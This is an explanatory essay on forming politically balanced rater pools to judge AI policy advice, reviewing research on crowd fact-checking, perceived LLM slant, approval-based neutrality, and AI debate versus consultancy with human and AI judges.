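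Quotas on known features can sometimes make the representation of an unmeasured opinion vary less from one draw to the next. Equality by Lot's *Paper: No Stratification Without Representation* (2019) quotes a case study in which such quotas reduced chance variation in an opinion group's share of seats by as much as adding several seats would. But they reduce only chance variation. If Conservatives of every age and level of climate concern are less likely to volunteer, quotas for age and concern won't correct their underrepresentation.

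Assemblies also differ from a counterbalanced pool in that they aim to match the population's mix of views. Climate Assembly UK roughly did so, with 90 members who were very or fairly concerned about climate change and 19 who were not very or not at all concerned. A counterbalanced pool of 110 would have 55 from each side.

### More than two positions

Climate Assembly UK's organisers deliberately over-represented the less concerned groups by about three people. This extra representation went entirely to the milder group:

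| Attitude to climate change | Seats in proportion to the population | Actual seats |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 57.0 | 54 |
| Fairly concerned | 36.5 | 36 |
| Not very concerned | 10.2 | 16 |
| Not at all concerned | 5.6 | 3 |

*Evaluation of CAUK*, a study of the assembly, found that its members were broadly representative on climate change, which was true for most purposes. But a developer who merges positions into two sides could likewise fill the opposing side with people who only mildly dislike the charge.

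People may also take the same side for different reasons. Coxcoon (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of politically right-leaning residents’ attitudes to climate assemblies*, studied resistance to climate policies in rural England. Conservatives' resistance came from a wish to protect the countryside and a sense of national identity. Resistance among supporters of Reform UK, a party further to the right, had a substantially different and more ideological structure.

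Giving each position an equal share of seats doesn't always cancel the bias. Suppose a third of raters want to charge everyone, a third want to exempt night workers and a third want no charge. They add 2 points to a memo they agree with, take 2 off the opposite extreme and treat a neighbouring position neutrally:

| Memo recommends | Raters who want a full charge | Raters who want an exemption | Raters who want no charge | Average error |
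|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging everyone | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Exempting night workers | 0 | +2 | 0 | +0.67 |
| Charging no one | −2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |

The compromise memo gains two-thirds of a point because its supporters rate it higher and nobody rates it lower. Given these effects, recruiting only from the two ends would remove the advantage.

Leaving out a group would be a mistake if the positions didn't lie on a line. Suppose the choice is between a charge, a tram line and more cycle lanes, with one memo for each. Every rater adds 2 points to the memo for the proposal she favours and takes 2 points off each of the others. If a third of the raters favour each proposal, every memo's average changes by (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or −0.67 points, and the ranking is unaffected. If the developer left out the people who want cycle lanes, the cycle-lane memo would lose 2 points from every remaining rater.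 The other two memos' averages wouldn't change, because each would gain 2 points from half the pool and lose 2 from the other half.

To find out which case applies, she can write three matched versions of a memo and test each version on each group. This requires nine averages, instead of four for a two-sided question. The number of combinations also grows faster when each dimension has three positions. Three such dimensions produce 27 combinations, although nine well-chosen profiles can include every pair of positions from different dimensions exactly once.

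### Choosing the dimensions or discovering them

A developer who wants the forecast-based memo to win can keep supporters and opponents balanced but leave trust in forecasts off the list of dimensions. The same omission can happen by accident if everyone on her team trusts forecasts and nobody thinks to ask about it.

As a safeguard, a group campaigning for the charge and a group campaigning against it can each nominate a dimension before anyone writes the memos. The developer can also measure some views that she doesn't balance, such as trust in AI, and publish their distribution in the pool. Critics could then see an imbalance without having to survey the raters afterwards, as happened in Herefordshire.

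Alternatively, she can infer the dimensions from the ratings themselves. Community Notes, which adds users' corrections and context to posts on the social network X, places raters on a viewpoint scale by looking at who tends to agree with whom. For the charge, a developer could ask a trial group to score four equally good memos. If each rater adds or subtracts one point for the recommendation and one point for the type of evidence, their marks will differ from the memos' true quality like this:

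| Rater | For the charge, using a forecast | For the charge, using interviews | Against the charge, using a forecast | Against the charge, using interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter who trusts forecasts | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Supporter who distrusts forecasts | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Opponent who trusts forecasts | 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Opponent who distrusts forecasts | −2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

Someone who knew nothing about these raters could see that the first and last are opposites, that the middle two are also opposites, and that the two pairs disagree about different memos. It takes two dimensions to explain this pattern. The method can therefore reveal a disagreement that nobody thought to ask about.

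It can do so only if the memos vary in the right ways. Suppose the trial used only the first and last memos, so that the memo for the charge relied on a forecast and the memo against it relied on interviews. The middle two raters would give both memos the scores they deserved. They would look neutral, although one supports the charge and the other opposes it.

Analysts also have to name the dimensions they infer, and they may choose the wrong names. Even a questionnaire designed to measure a particular dimension can mislead. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave three political tests to 26 AI models. The "social" scale of one test, the Political Compass, runs from libertarian to authoritarian, but the models' scores on it had a correlation of only 0.03 with another test's measure of authority and 0.72 with that test's measure of cultural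 progressivism. People's answers may follow a different pattern, but a name given to a dimension after it is inferred deserves at least as much suspicion as a questionnaire's label.

A more serious problem is that raters also disagree because some know more than others. If half the trial group notices that a memo relies on a misread table and the other half doesn't, the strongest pattern in the ratings may be the split between careful and careless readers. Balancing the pool on that dimension would reserve half of it for people who miss mistakes.

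If the developer chooses dimensions in advance, she can screen people for them, whereas she can't infer dimensions until people have rated something. She can combine the approaches by starting with the dimensions that both campaigns nominate, running a trial with varied memos, and looking for disagreements that remain within each side. If supporters split over every memo that uses a forecast, she should ask them why before adding a quota, because some may distrust forecasts on principle, while others may have found a mistake in this one.

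## How well do politically balanced crowds judge news and AI answers?

The examples so far have assumed that each memo deserves a particular mark, but nobody can look up the correct mark for real policy advice. News articles come closer to having one because a professional can research whether their claims are true, so researchers have used them to test whether crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans give accurate ratings. More recently, researchers have asked people on both sides to rate AI models' answers to political questions, which can't be checked this way.

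### Eight readers against three fact-checkers

Allen and colleagues, who argued that symmetric bias cancels out, tested balanced crowds on 207 articles. The articles came from a larger set supplied by Facebook, whose software had favoured widely shared or suspicious stories. The researchers removed dead links and articles whose headline and opening sentence made no factual claim, then drew the 207 at random from the rest. Three professional fact-checkers read every article in full and researched its main claim. The 1,128 American crowdworkers each saw only the headline and opening sentence of 20 articles, and spent about 36 seconds on each article. Everyone rated the articles on seven scales, such as how true, reliable and unbiased they were, and the researchers averaged the seven ratings.

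To form balanced crowds, the researchers repeatedly drew equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from the people who had rated each article. Their benchmark was the average correlation between the fact-checkers' own ratings, 0.62. When raters could see the publisher's name, the average rating of a crowd of eight correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, not significantly below the benchmark. With 22 people, the correlation reached 0.66, significantly above it. Without the publisher's name, a crowd needed 12 people to do about as well as the crowd of eight.

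This comparison favours the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than one fact-checker's ratings. If the three fact-checkers' ratings are equally spread out, a correlation of 0.66 with their average corresponds to 0.66 × √((1 + 2 × 0.62)/3), or about 0.57, with a single fact-checker. The average correlation between fact-checkers was 0.62, so on that basis the crowd of 22 nearly matched a fact-checker.

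The crowd did much worse on articles that divided the fact-checkers. The three fact-checkers put 102 articles in the same category (true, misleading, false or not sure) and disagreed about the other 105. Allen and colleagues calculated how often a crowd of 26 would rate a randomly chosen true article above a randomly chosen one that was not true. The crowd succeeded 90% to 92% of the time on the unanimous articles and 74% to 78% on the disputed ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the drop may come from how the correct answer was decided, since for a disputed article it was usually a two-to-one verdict. But a memo on whether to adopt a congestion charge is more like the disputed articles, because informed people disagree about it too.

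### Would Democrats alone have done as well?

Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than Republicans did, but a crowd of 26 Democrats did not significantly outperform a balanced crowd of 26 at matching the fact-checkers' ratings (correlation, *P* = 0.35) or at identifying true articles (*P* = 0.18). The Republicans who replaced half the Democrats were less accurate by this measure, but their mistakes were different enough to cancel some of the noise in the Democrats' ratings.

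A difference that isn't significant may still be real. At smaller sizes, crowds of Democrats needed only about half as many people to match the agreement between fact-checkers. A second study found a clearer gap. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, had 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rate how misleading each of 368 articles was, including nearly all of Allen and colleagues' set. One group of raters simply opened the article. A second also had to search for evidence, and a third reviewed links that the second group had found. The researchers then calculated how many raters it took to predict a journalist's ratings as well as another journalist could:

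| Raters | Article only | Own search | Other raters' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed panel | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Liberals only | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Conservatives only | More than 18 | 5.5 | 9.7 |

A figure of 7.7 means using seven raters for some articles and eight for others. When raters did their own searches, about seven liberals predicted a journalist's ratings as well as a panel of three journalists could, while a mixed panel needed about 15 people. Measured by agreement with professionals, balance did not improve accuracy in either study, and balanced panels needed more raters to reach the same level of agreement.

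Balance offered some protection from the charge of bias. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans and half of all Americans considered fact-checkers biased. It is hard to accuse a crowd of leaning left when half its members prefer the Republicans. The researchers did not pay raters extra for agreeing with the fact-checkers, because that would have exposed the crowd to the same complaint.

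This protection may be worth paying for. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had been warned that it was biased against their party. A city's AI adviser could also become less persuasive if people thought it was biased against them, even if its advice was sound. But who checks a claim may matter less than this suggests. *Trust the crowd* found that crowdsourced fact-checks reduced people's confidence in false claims as much as expert ones did. If distrust of experts were the main obstacle, the crowdsourced checks would probably have worked better.

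### When the yardstick may lean

Both studies measured accuracy by agreement with professionals. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* warns that human error and bias can affect their judgements, and recommends comparing several fact-checkers.

If the experts used as a benchmark are biased, a balanced crowd can look less accurate than it is. Suppose a memo supporting the congestion charge deserves a 6, but the transport experts who check it support the charge and give it an 8. A pool of supporters also gives it an 8, while a balanced pool gives it a 6. Measured against the experts' score, the supporters appear exactly right and the balanced pool appears two points off, even though its score is correct.

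Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that a group of raters can share an error because of ideology or a lack of expertise. Liberals' ratings were closer to the journalists', but the data don't show whether this is because liberals judged the articles better or because the journalists shared their politics.

Two of Allen and colleagues' results suggest that shared politics doesn't fully explain why Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did. The gap also appeared on nonpolitical articles, where a liberal bias would have had less effect. And in both parties, people who knew more about politics agreed more with the fact-checkers. If the verdicts mainly reflected liberal opinion, one might expect well-informed Republicans to disagree with them more than other Republicans did. Neither result rules out bias on the political articles, where the fact-checkers also agreed least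 with one another.

### Fresh stories from unreliable sites

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) tested crowds on harder material in *Moderating with the Mob*. They collected 12,883 ratings of 135 popular articles within 72 hours of publication and concluded that crowds could not match professional fact-checkers. Two members of the team describe the comparison in *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021). On each of 39 days, the researchers took the most popular article from each of three groups of low-quality sites: left-leaning, right-leaning and neither. About 90 Americans rated each article, and the fact-checkers' most common verdict counted as correct.

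A single fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. Crowds that went with their own most common answer stayed below 63%, well short of that, whether the researchers chose members at random or balanced them by ideology. Crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining the ratings reached 68%, close to a professional benchmark of 69.4% for the articles in that test.

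Sanderson and Tucker give three main differences from Allen and colleagues' study:

| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of articles | Mainstream and low-quality sites | Low-quality sites only |
| Age when rated | Often months or years | Up to 72 hours |
| What the crowd saw | Headline and opening sentence | Full article |

The gap could exist because mainstream stories may be easier to judge, because the truth about an old story is often well known by the time a rater sees it, or because a full article gives a false story more room to seem convincing. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not audit how Facebook chose the articles and that the company might have supplied an easy set. However, their crowd did even better on headlines that researchers had picked, so Facebook's articles were at least harder than those.

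Later research supports the idea that the choice of articles matters. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On average, people rated true news 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false news. But most of the experiments took their false stories from fact-checking websites. Three papers instead collected headlines automatically and had people rate them soon after publication. Participants in those studies were worse at telling true from false and too ready to believe what they read. An AI memo about a new proposal is more like those fresh headlines, because no one has published a check of it yet.

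The same meta-analysis contains some of the best evidence that balancing can work. When news went against their politics, people rated true and false stories as less accurate by similar amounts, and their ability to tell the two apart didn't change significantly. Suppose a Democrat gives true stories 7 and false ones 4 when they suit her party, and 6 and 3 when they don't. The gap between true and false stays at three points, and averaging her ratings with those of a Republican with the opposite preference would cancel the one-point shift. Pfänder and Altay's figures imply a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations in each rating, or 0.8 points if ratings have a standard deviation of 2. That is close to the one-point gap that Ditto and colleagues' meta-analysis implies. But Pfänder and Altay's result combines Democrats and Republicans, so it doesn't show that the two parties' shifts are equal.

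Some crowds are less consistent. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports an experiment in which American crowdworkers used a search engine to check statements by American and Australian politicians. The workers agreed little with one another, and their backgrounds affected their judgements. *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (2023) also found biases among crowdworkers identifying political content, and preliminary evidence that combining the judgements of different kinds of people reduces these biases.

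Most of these experiments also assigned articles to raters. *Trust the crowd* notes that on platforms where people choose what to check, they more often check claims by those with opposing views. The developer of a rater pool should therefore assign the memos herself. Otherwise, opponents of the charge may rate mainly the memos they want to attack.

### Both parties see the same slant

Researchers have mostly asked people which way AI answers to political questions lean. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the largest such study. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants compared anonymous answers in pairs. Grimmer told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that the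 researchers asked them which answer was more biased, whether both or neither were, and in which direction.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Hall describes a later round, with models released by late summer 2025, in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of five major models, and Republicans again saw more slant than Democrats in every model.

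When both parties rate an answer as left-leaning, Republican hostility to AI companies is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Democrats have no such reason to rate it that way. If Republicans exaggerate the slant and Democrats understate it, the true slant lies somewhere between their ratings. In that case, an answer that both parties rate left of neutral does lean left, though it's unclear how far.

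This reasoning fails if both parties share a mistaken idea of where neutral is. American Democrats and Republicans might both call an answer left-leaning when voters in another country would consider it centrist. In Resnick and colleagues' experiment, liberals and conservatives agreed most when they reviewed the same links, with a correlation of 0.90 between their average ratings, compared with 0.88 when they searched for themselves. Yet large panels matched the journalists better when members did their own searches. The researchers suggest that reading the same links may have led people into the same mistakes.

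Raters can judge slant correctly without judging quality. Supporters and opponents of the congestion charge would both recognise that a memo recommending the charge leans towards it. The developer can learn from their agreement which side the memo takes, but not whether the evidence justifies taking it.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told models to be neutral. Harrison reports that users saw less bias in the resulting answers and considered them better. Users were also more likely to trust these answers. The Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant particularly among Republicans. The neutral answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance".

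Free Systems reports that Republicans rated the quality of right-leaning answers higher than Democrats did, while Democrats preferred left-leaning ones. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that people had judged unslanted. This could be because neutral answers are better, or because people are less likely to call an answer slanted when they like it. Free Systems also warns that AI models often judge slant differently from people, so a developer can't yet replace raters from both sides with an AI judge.

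### Answers that both sides approve

A more recent experiment, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), divided people by their position on each issue instead of their party. It recruited 7,434 Americans and gave each of them four of 20 controversial issues, such as abortion and gun control. For each issue, participants first answered a standard policy question, which determined their side. They then read one answer from an unnamed AI model to a question adapted from a Reddit post, and rated the answer on seven statements.

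The answers came from five models released by early 2026. The researchers also had one of them, GPT 5.4, write answers that argued for one side and answers that gave each side a short paragraph. They converted approval to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neither approval nor disapproval. The last column here is the score that a pool with equal numbers on each side would give:

| AI answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Equal sides |
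|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| GPT, a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The two-paragraph answer wins with equal numbers of raters from each side, but if nine in ten raters were on the liberal side, the one-sided liberal answer would beat it, 0.72 to 0.69.

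The one-sided answers also allow a rough comparison of the two sides' biases. Among people on the conservative side, approval was 0.27 higher for the answer that argued their case than for the opposing answer, and the gap was the same among people on the liberal side. If the two answers were equally good, the prior-agreement effect was therefore about 0.14 on both sides. Balancing requires this symmetry. But the answers were not matched versions, and an average over 20 issues may not show differences on particular issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the two-paragraph answer than for the one that argued their side, compared with an average loss of under 10%.

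Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. This result is more impressive because participants had stated their position just before reading, which may have encouraged them to rate as partisans. Still, some people objected to hearing the other side at all. One opponent of school vouchers complained about a two-paragraph answer: "There are not two sides of this coin".

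Grok's default answers had an average difference of only 0.01 between the sides, as small as that of the two-paragraph answers, but both sides liked them less. Stray and colleagues therefore look for answers that win as much approval as possible from both sides, not just equal approval.

### From approval to sound advice

High approval from both sides doesn't prove that an answer is accurate. Stray and colleagues chose disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and avoided factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also focused on contentious questions without clear right answers. Neither study tested whether raters would notice a factual mistake.

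Participants in Stray and colleagues' experiment also didn't distinguish well between the qualities they were rating. Their ratings of approval, bias, fairness and whether the response summarised the issue well were all strongly correlated, much like the marks of Mahoney's reviewers. Their average fairness ratings for an answer that argued only for their own side and one that presented both sides differed by at most 2%. Averaging across the two sides can correct for some of this favouritism, but a partisan's fairness rating is a poor guide to whether an answer left something out.

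Suppose an AI memo gives supporters and opponents of the congestion charge a paragraph each, but reports that a charge elsewhere cut traffic by 30% when the study it cites found 13%. Raters on both sides might see no slant and approve of the memo. The news experiments are more relevant to this error than to slant, because a rater can look up the figure. Before asking for an overall mark, the developer could pay raters to search for evidence on each factual claim, as Resnick and colleagues did.

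That precaution may work less well for AI advice than for news. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people who researched an AI model's answers became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong, often because they found nothing that contradicted the model. Other sources are more likely to have covered the claims in a popular news story than a traffic forecast written for one city. Raters will need the cited study itself and enough time to read it.

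Hall acknowledges that an answer users consider neutral may be inaccurate, and that an accurate answer may seem biased. He recalls that in 2024 Google's Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeting of memes had harmed society more. If the evidence clearly showed that a proposed charge would fail, a memo that treated the question as open would seem less slanted to many readers than one that predicted failure, but it would be worse advice.

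## How do people with opposing beliefs judge AI advisers?

The people who rated news articles and political answers judged fixed texts. An AI adviser can also argue its case and answer questions, and two experiments tested how people with opposing beliefs respond when it does. Both compared consultancy with debate. In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for one answer and a person, the judge, decides whether to accept it. In debate, two AI advisers argue for opposing answers and the judge chooses between them.

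### Mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims

In the first experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 Americans to find 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Both groups assessed claims from a set of 121, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had already checked each claim against journal articles.

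A judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident she was. She then went through three rounds with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and answered again. The AI could quote sources, but the judge couldn't look them up. In consultancy, the experimenters told the adviser which answer to defend, and it was the right one about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind. The table shows how often judges were right before and after:

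| Set-up | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 64.2% → 71.1% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 63.4% → 56.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Consultancy, adviser agreed with judge's first answer | 61.3% → 59.5% | 58.8% → 63.2% | 60.0% → 61.3% |
| Consultancy, adviser disagreed with it | 65.5% → 52.6% | 59.8% → 65.4% | 62.8% → 58.7% |

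With a lone adviser, mainstream judges became about seven points less accurate and sceptics five points more accurate. Because the pool was almost evenly split, these changes nearly cancelled, and pooled accuracy barely fell.

One can work out why from Rahman and colleagues' detailed figures, which give the share of sessions in which the judge ended up with the adviser's answer:

| Adviser's answer | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
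|---|---|---|
| Right, same as judge's first answer | 91% | 88% |
| Wrong, same as judge's first answer | 91% | 72% |
| Right, different from judge's first answer | 78% | 72% |
| Wrong, different from judge's first answer | 61% | 39% |

Overall, mainstream judges ended up agreeing with the adviser in 78% of sessions and sceptics in 67%. Anyone who always believes an adviser that is right half the time will also be right half the time, so the more trusting side was at greater risk of being wrong. Most of the difference between the sides came from sessions in which the adviser was wrong, because sceptics were much better at resisting wrong advice.

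Both sides still favoured advice that matched their first answer. Mainstream judges accepted it 91% of the time, compared with 66% for advice that contradicted them. For sceptics, the figures were 82% and 52%. Chance could explain the difference between these gaps of 25 and 29 points. So prior agreement had about the same effect on both sides, but they differed in how much they trusted the adviser. Recruiting equal numbers by their views on COVID-19 had not balanced that trust.

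These opposite movements could still be partly luck. Under consultancy, mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 52 sessions and from wrong to right in 35, while sceptics went from right to wrong in 33 and from wrong to right in 44. Rahman and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for the same person judging several claims, and found no significant difference in final accuracy between the two sides (*p* = 0.11).

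Debate helped both sides by seven points, but its ten-point lead over consultancy is hard to interpret. The researchers picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates because they had engaged thoughtfully in the consultancy sessions, so the debates had more practised and probably better judges. The lead also depends on how often a lone adviser is wrong. Mainstream judges were right in 86% of sessions when their adviser was right and 29% when it was wrong. For sceptics, the figures were 82% and 47%. At those rates, if the adviser had been right three times in four, mainstream judges would have been right about 72% of the time and sceptics about 73%, slightly more often than after debate.

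### Reporting each side separately

A developer who publishes only the pooled result of a balanced panel can miss a change that helps one side and hurts the other. Suppose she plants false traffic figures in some memos about a congestion charge and tests two versions of her AI adviser. With the first version, supporters and opponents of the charge both catch half the false figures. With the second, which writes more warmly, supporters catch 40% and opponents 60%. The pooled rate is 50% both times, even though the warmer style has made supporters worse at spotting the false figures.

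Separate rates for each side are less precise than a pooled rate. If 100 raters, 50 from each side, check one mistake each, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for the pooled rate, 14 for each side's rate and 20 for the gap between them, so the 20-point gap in this example would be only just detectable. The developer should also choose the comparison before she sees the results, because if she also splits the raters by age, party, income and trust in AI, she will probably find a gap somewhere by chance.

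Separate figures also reveal when two pools differ only in their make-up, which turns out to matter in the second experiment.

### True and false beliefs about supersonic aircraft

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, exascale computers and mirror-image molecules. A participant's side depended on which of two general statements she chose, for instance that humans have or haven't built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. She then chose between two specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it paid for research into them and gave up. After reading a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or questioning a single copy, she chose again.

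The study analysed 507 people, split about equally between true and false starting beliefs. Each judged only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could improve with practice. When one side was too large, the researchers randomly dropped responses from it, but the consultancy group still had 48 people with a true belief and 32 with a false one.

The researchers also tried three ways of using several judges, a discussion and two kinds of vote. In the discussion condition, two to four people who had read a debate talked about it for three to ten minutes in a chat room with a neutral coordinator, then answered individually. For the votes, the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three, without having them meet, and counted their answers either equally or with more weight for confident judges. In the voting rows, the first two columns divide panels by the majority's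 starting belief.

| Set-up | True starting belief | False starting belief | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 60.4% → 58.3% | 37.5% → 34.4% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Debate, single judge | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Debate, then discussion | 66.2% → 71.4% | 30.0% → 48.0% | 52.0% → 62.2% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 66.7% → 83.3% | 19.4% → 41.7% | 43.1% → 62.5% |
| Debate, then weighted vote | 72.2% → 86.1% | 19.4% → 44.4% | 45.8% → 65.3% |

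Under consultancy, both sides became slightly less accurate, whereas in Rahman and colleagues' experiment the two sides moved in opposite directions. The judges' average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Debate did better. Among the 92 single judges, 19 went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Thirteen of the 19 had started with the false general belief. The overall improvement was statistically significant, but the improvement within each side was not, because the groups were small. These judges also happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, which left them plenty of room to improve. Their final score was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

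Discussion did not improve accuracy. Before the discussions, 63.0% of those participants were right, and afterwards 62.2% were. Seven people switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and six switched from wrong to right. Participants' average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, one person discussed the debate with two AI judges, and the human judges' accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

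Members of the discussion group scored 63.0% after reading a debate but before talking, while single judges scored 57.6% on the same task. Part of this gap arose because about 60% of the discussion group had started with a true belief, compared with half of the single judges. Giving equal weight to people who started with true and false beliefs reduces the gap from 5.4 points to 3.0.

Voting produced the highest scores. Weighting the votes by confidence changed little, raising the number of panels that reached the right answer from 45 to 47 out of 72. Voting helped much less when most of a panel's members held a false belief, and most of those panels chose the wrong statement even after reading the debate.

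### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI judges. An AI model would already know most of the answers, so they wrote a true or false general belief into its instructions and asked it to judge from that perspective, while staying open to good arguments. Each row here rests on about 200 verdicts per side:

| AI judge and set-up | Given a true belief | Given a false belief | Average |
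|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 92.0% → 75.0% | 11.0% → 21.0% | 51.5% → 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 50.3% → 60.1% |

The opposing effects of debate cancel out more clearly for GPT-5.2 than for the COVID-19 judges. Debate made GPT-5.2 13 points more accurate when it had a true belief and 11 points less accurate when it had a false one. Both changes were far too large to be chance, but average accuracy rose by only one point. Debate made Gemini 2.5 Pro more accurate whether its belief was true or false, so its average rose too. In consultancy, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy moved towards 50% from both directions, as expected of a judge that defers to an adviser who is right half the time.

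The researchers then formed panels of three or seven AI judges. Every panel included judges with both beliefs, and one side had a majority of one. Some panels used only Claude Sonnet 4, while others used a mixture of five models, each with a different demographic description.

Discussion improved the mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven made up only of Claude fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Opposing beliefs were equally present in both kinds of panel, so they weren't enough to make discussion useful. Copies of one model probably share too many other errors. But members of the mixed panels differed in both model and demographic description, so the experiment can't show which difference helped. Adding more judges did not reliably improve any kind of panel.

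Some judges in the Claude panels gave up correct answers because they were outnumbered. In panels of three, judges who held the minority view after the debate switched 25% of the time during discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. Being right was little protection:

| Panel | Minority judges with a true belief who gave up the right answer | Minority judges with a false belief who adopted it |
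|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Low confidence doesn't explain this, since in the Claude panels of three, minority judges with a true belief were on average more confident than those with a false one. Carro and colleagues suggest that the wrong arguments may have been more persuasive, or that the model held false beliefs more firmly than true ones. The asymmetry within the Claude panels was not significant after they corrected for multiple tests, but its reversal in the mixed panels of seven was highly significant.

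When panels of three copies of Claude had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0%. Almost all of the loss came from panels whose majority had the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

### Can simulated raters replace recruited people?

If a model told to oppose the congestion charge responded like a real opponent, a developer could fill both halves of her pool in minutes without a screener. The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on how such models behave as judges.

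Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description of each of their human judges, covering age, education, politics and opinions on COVID-19. After debates in which the debaters also had this description, these AI judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a description. The researchers suggest that such judges could help supervise AI systems. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs was right about 51% of the time after debate, while people were right 58% of the time.

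Carro and colleagues think the difference may depend on how strongly an assigned belief overrides what the model learned in training. That seems plausible from the wording. A judge who doubts vaccines in general can still assess a claim about cloth masks on its merits, but one who has been told that supersonic aircraft don't exist can hardly accept that the United States banned them from carrying passengers.

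Neither kind of AI judge reproduced people's verdicts well. After debate, Rahman and colleagues' AI judges, which were given descriptions of the people they imitated, reached the same verdict as those people 66% of the time. Two independent judges who were right 70% and 78% of the time would agree about 61% of the time. GPT-4o without a description agreed with people slightly more often, at 68%. In consultancy, however, the description raised agreement from 52% to 65%.

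Carro and colleagues' AI judges exaggerated the difference between the sides. After debate, people who started with a true belief were right 26 percentage points more often than people who started with a false one. For Claude Sonnet 4, the gap was 85 points. A developer who relied on simulated supporters and opponents like these would conclude that the two sides hardly ever agree.

Another test of simulated people is closer to the developer's problem because one of its topics was a policy. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Participants read three Reddit comments on each topic, gave their views again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six AI models then tried to predict each person's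 responses.

None of the models could reproduce the spread of people's starting views from their demographics, personality and familiarity with the subject. All six produced too few people with strong opinions, which are the opinions a counterbalanced pool has to cancel. When the researchers supplied each person's real starting view, the predictions from five of the models were no longer significantly too high or too low on average. Removing the demographics and personality then made no consistent difference.

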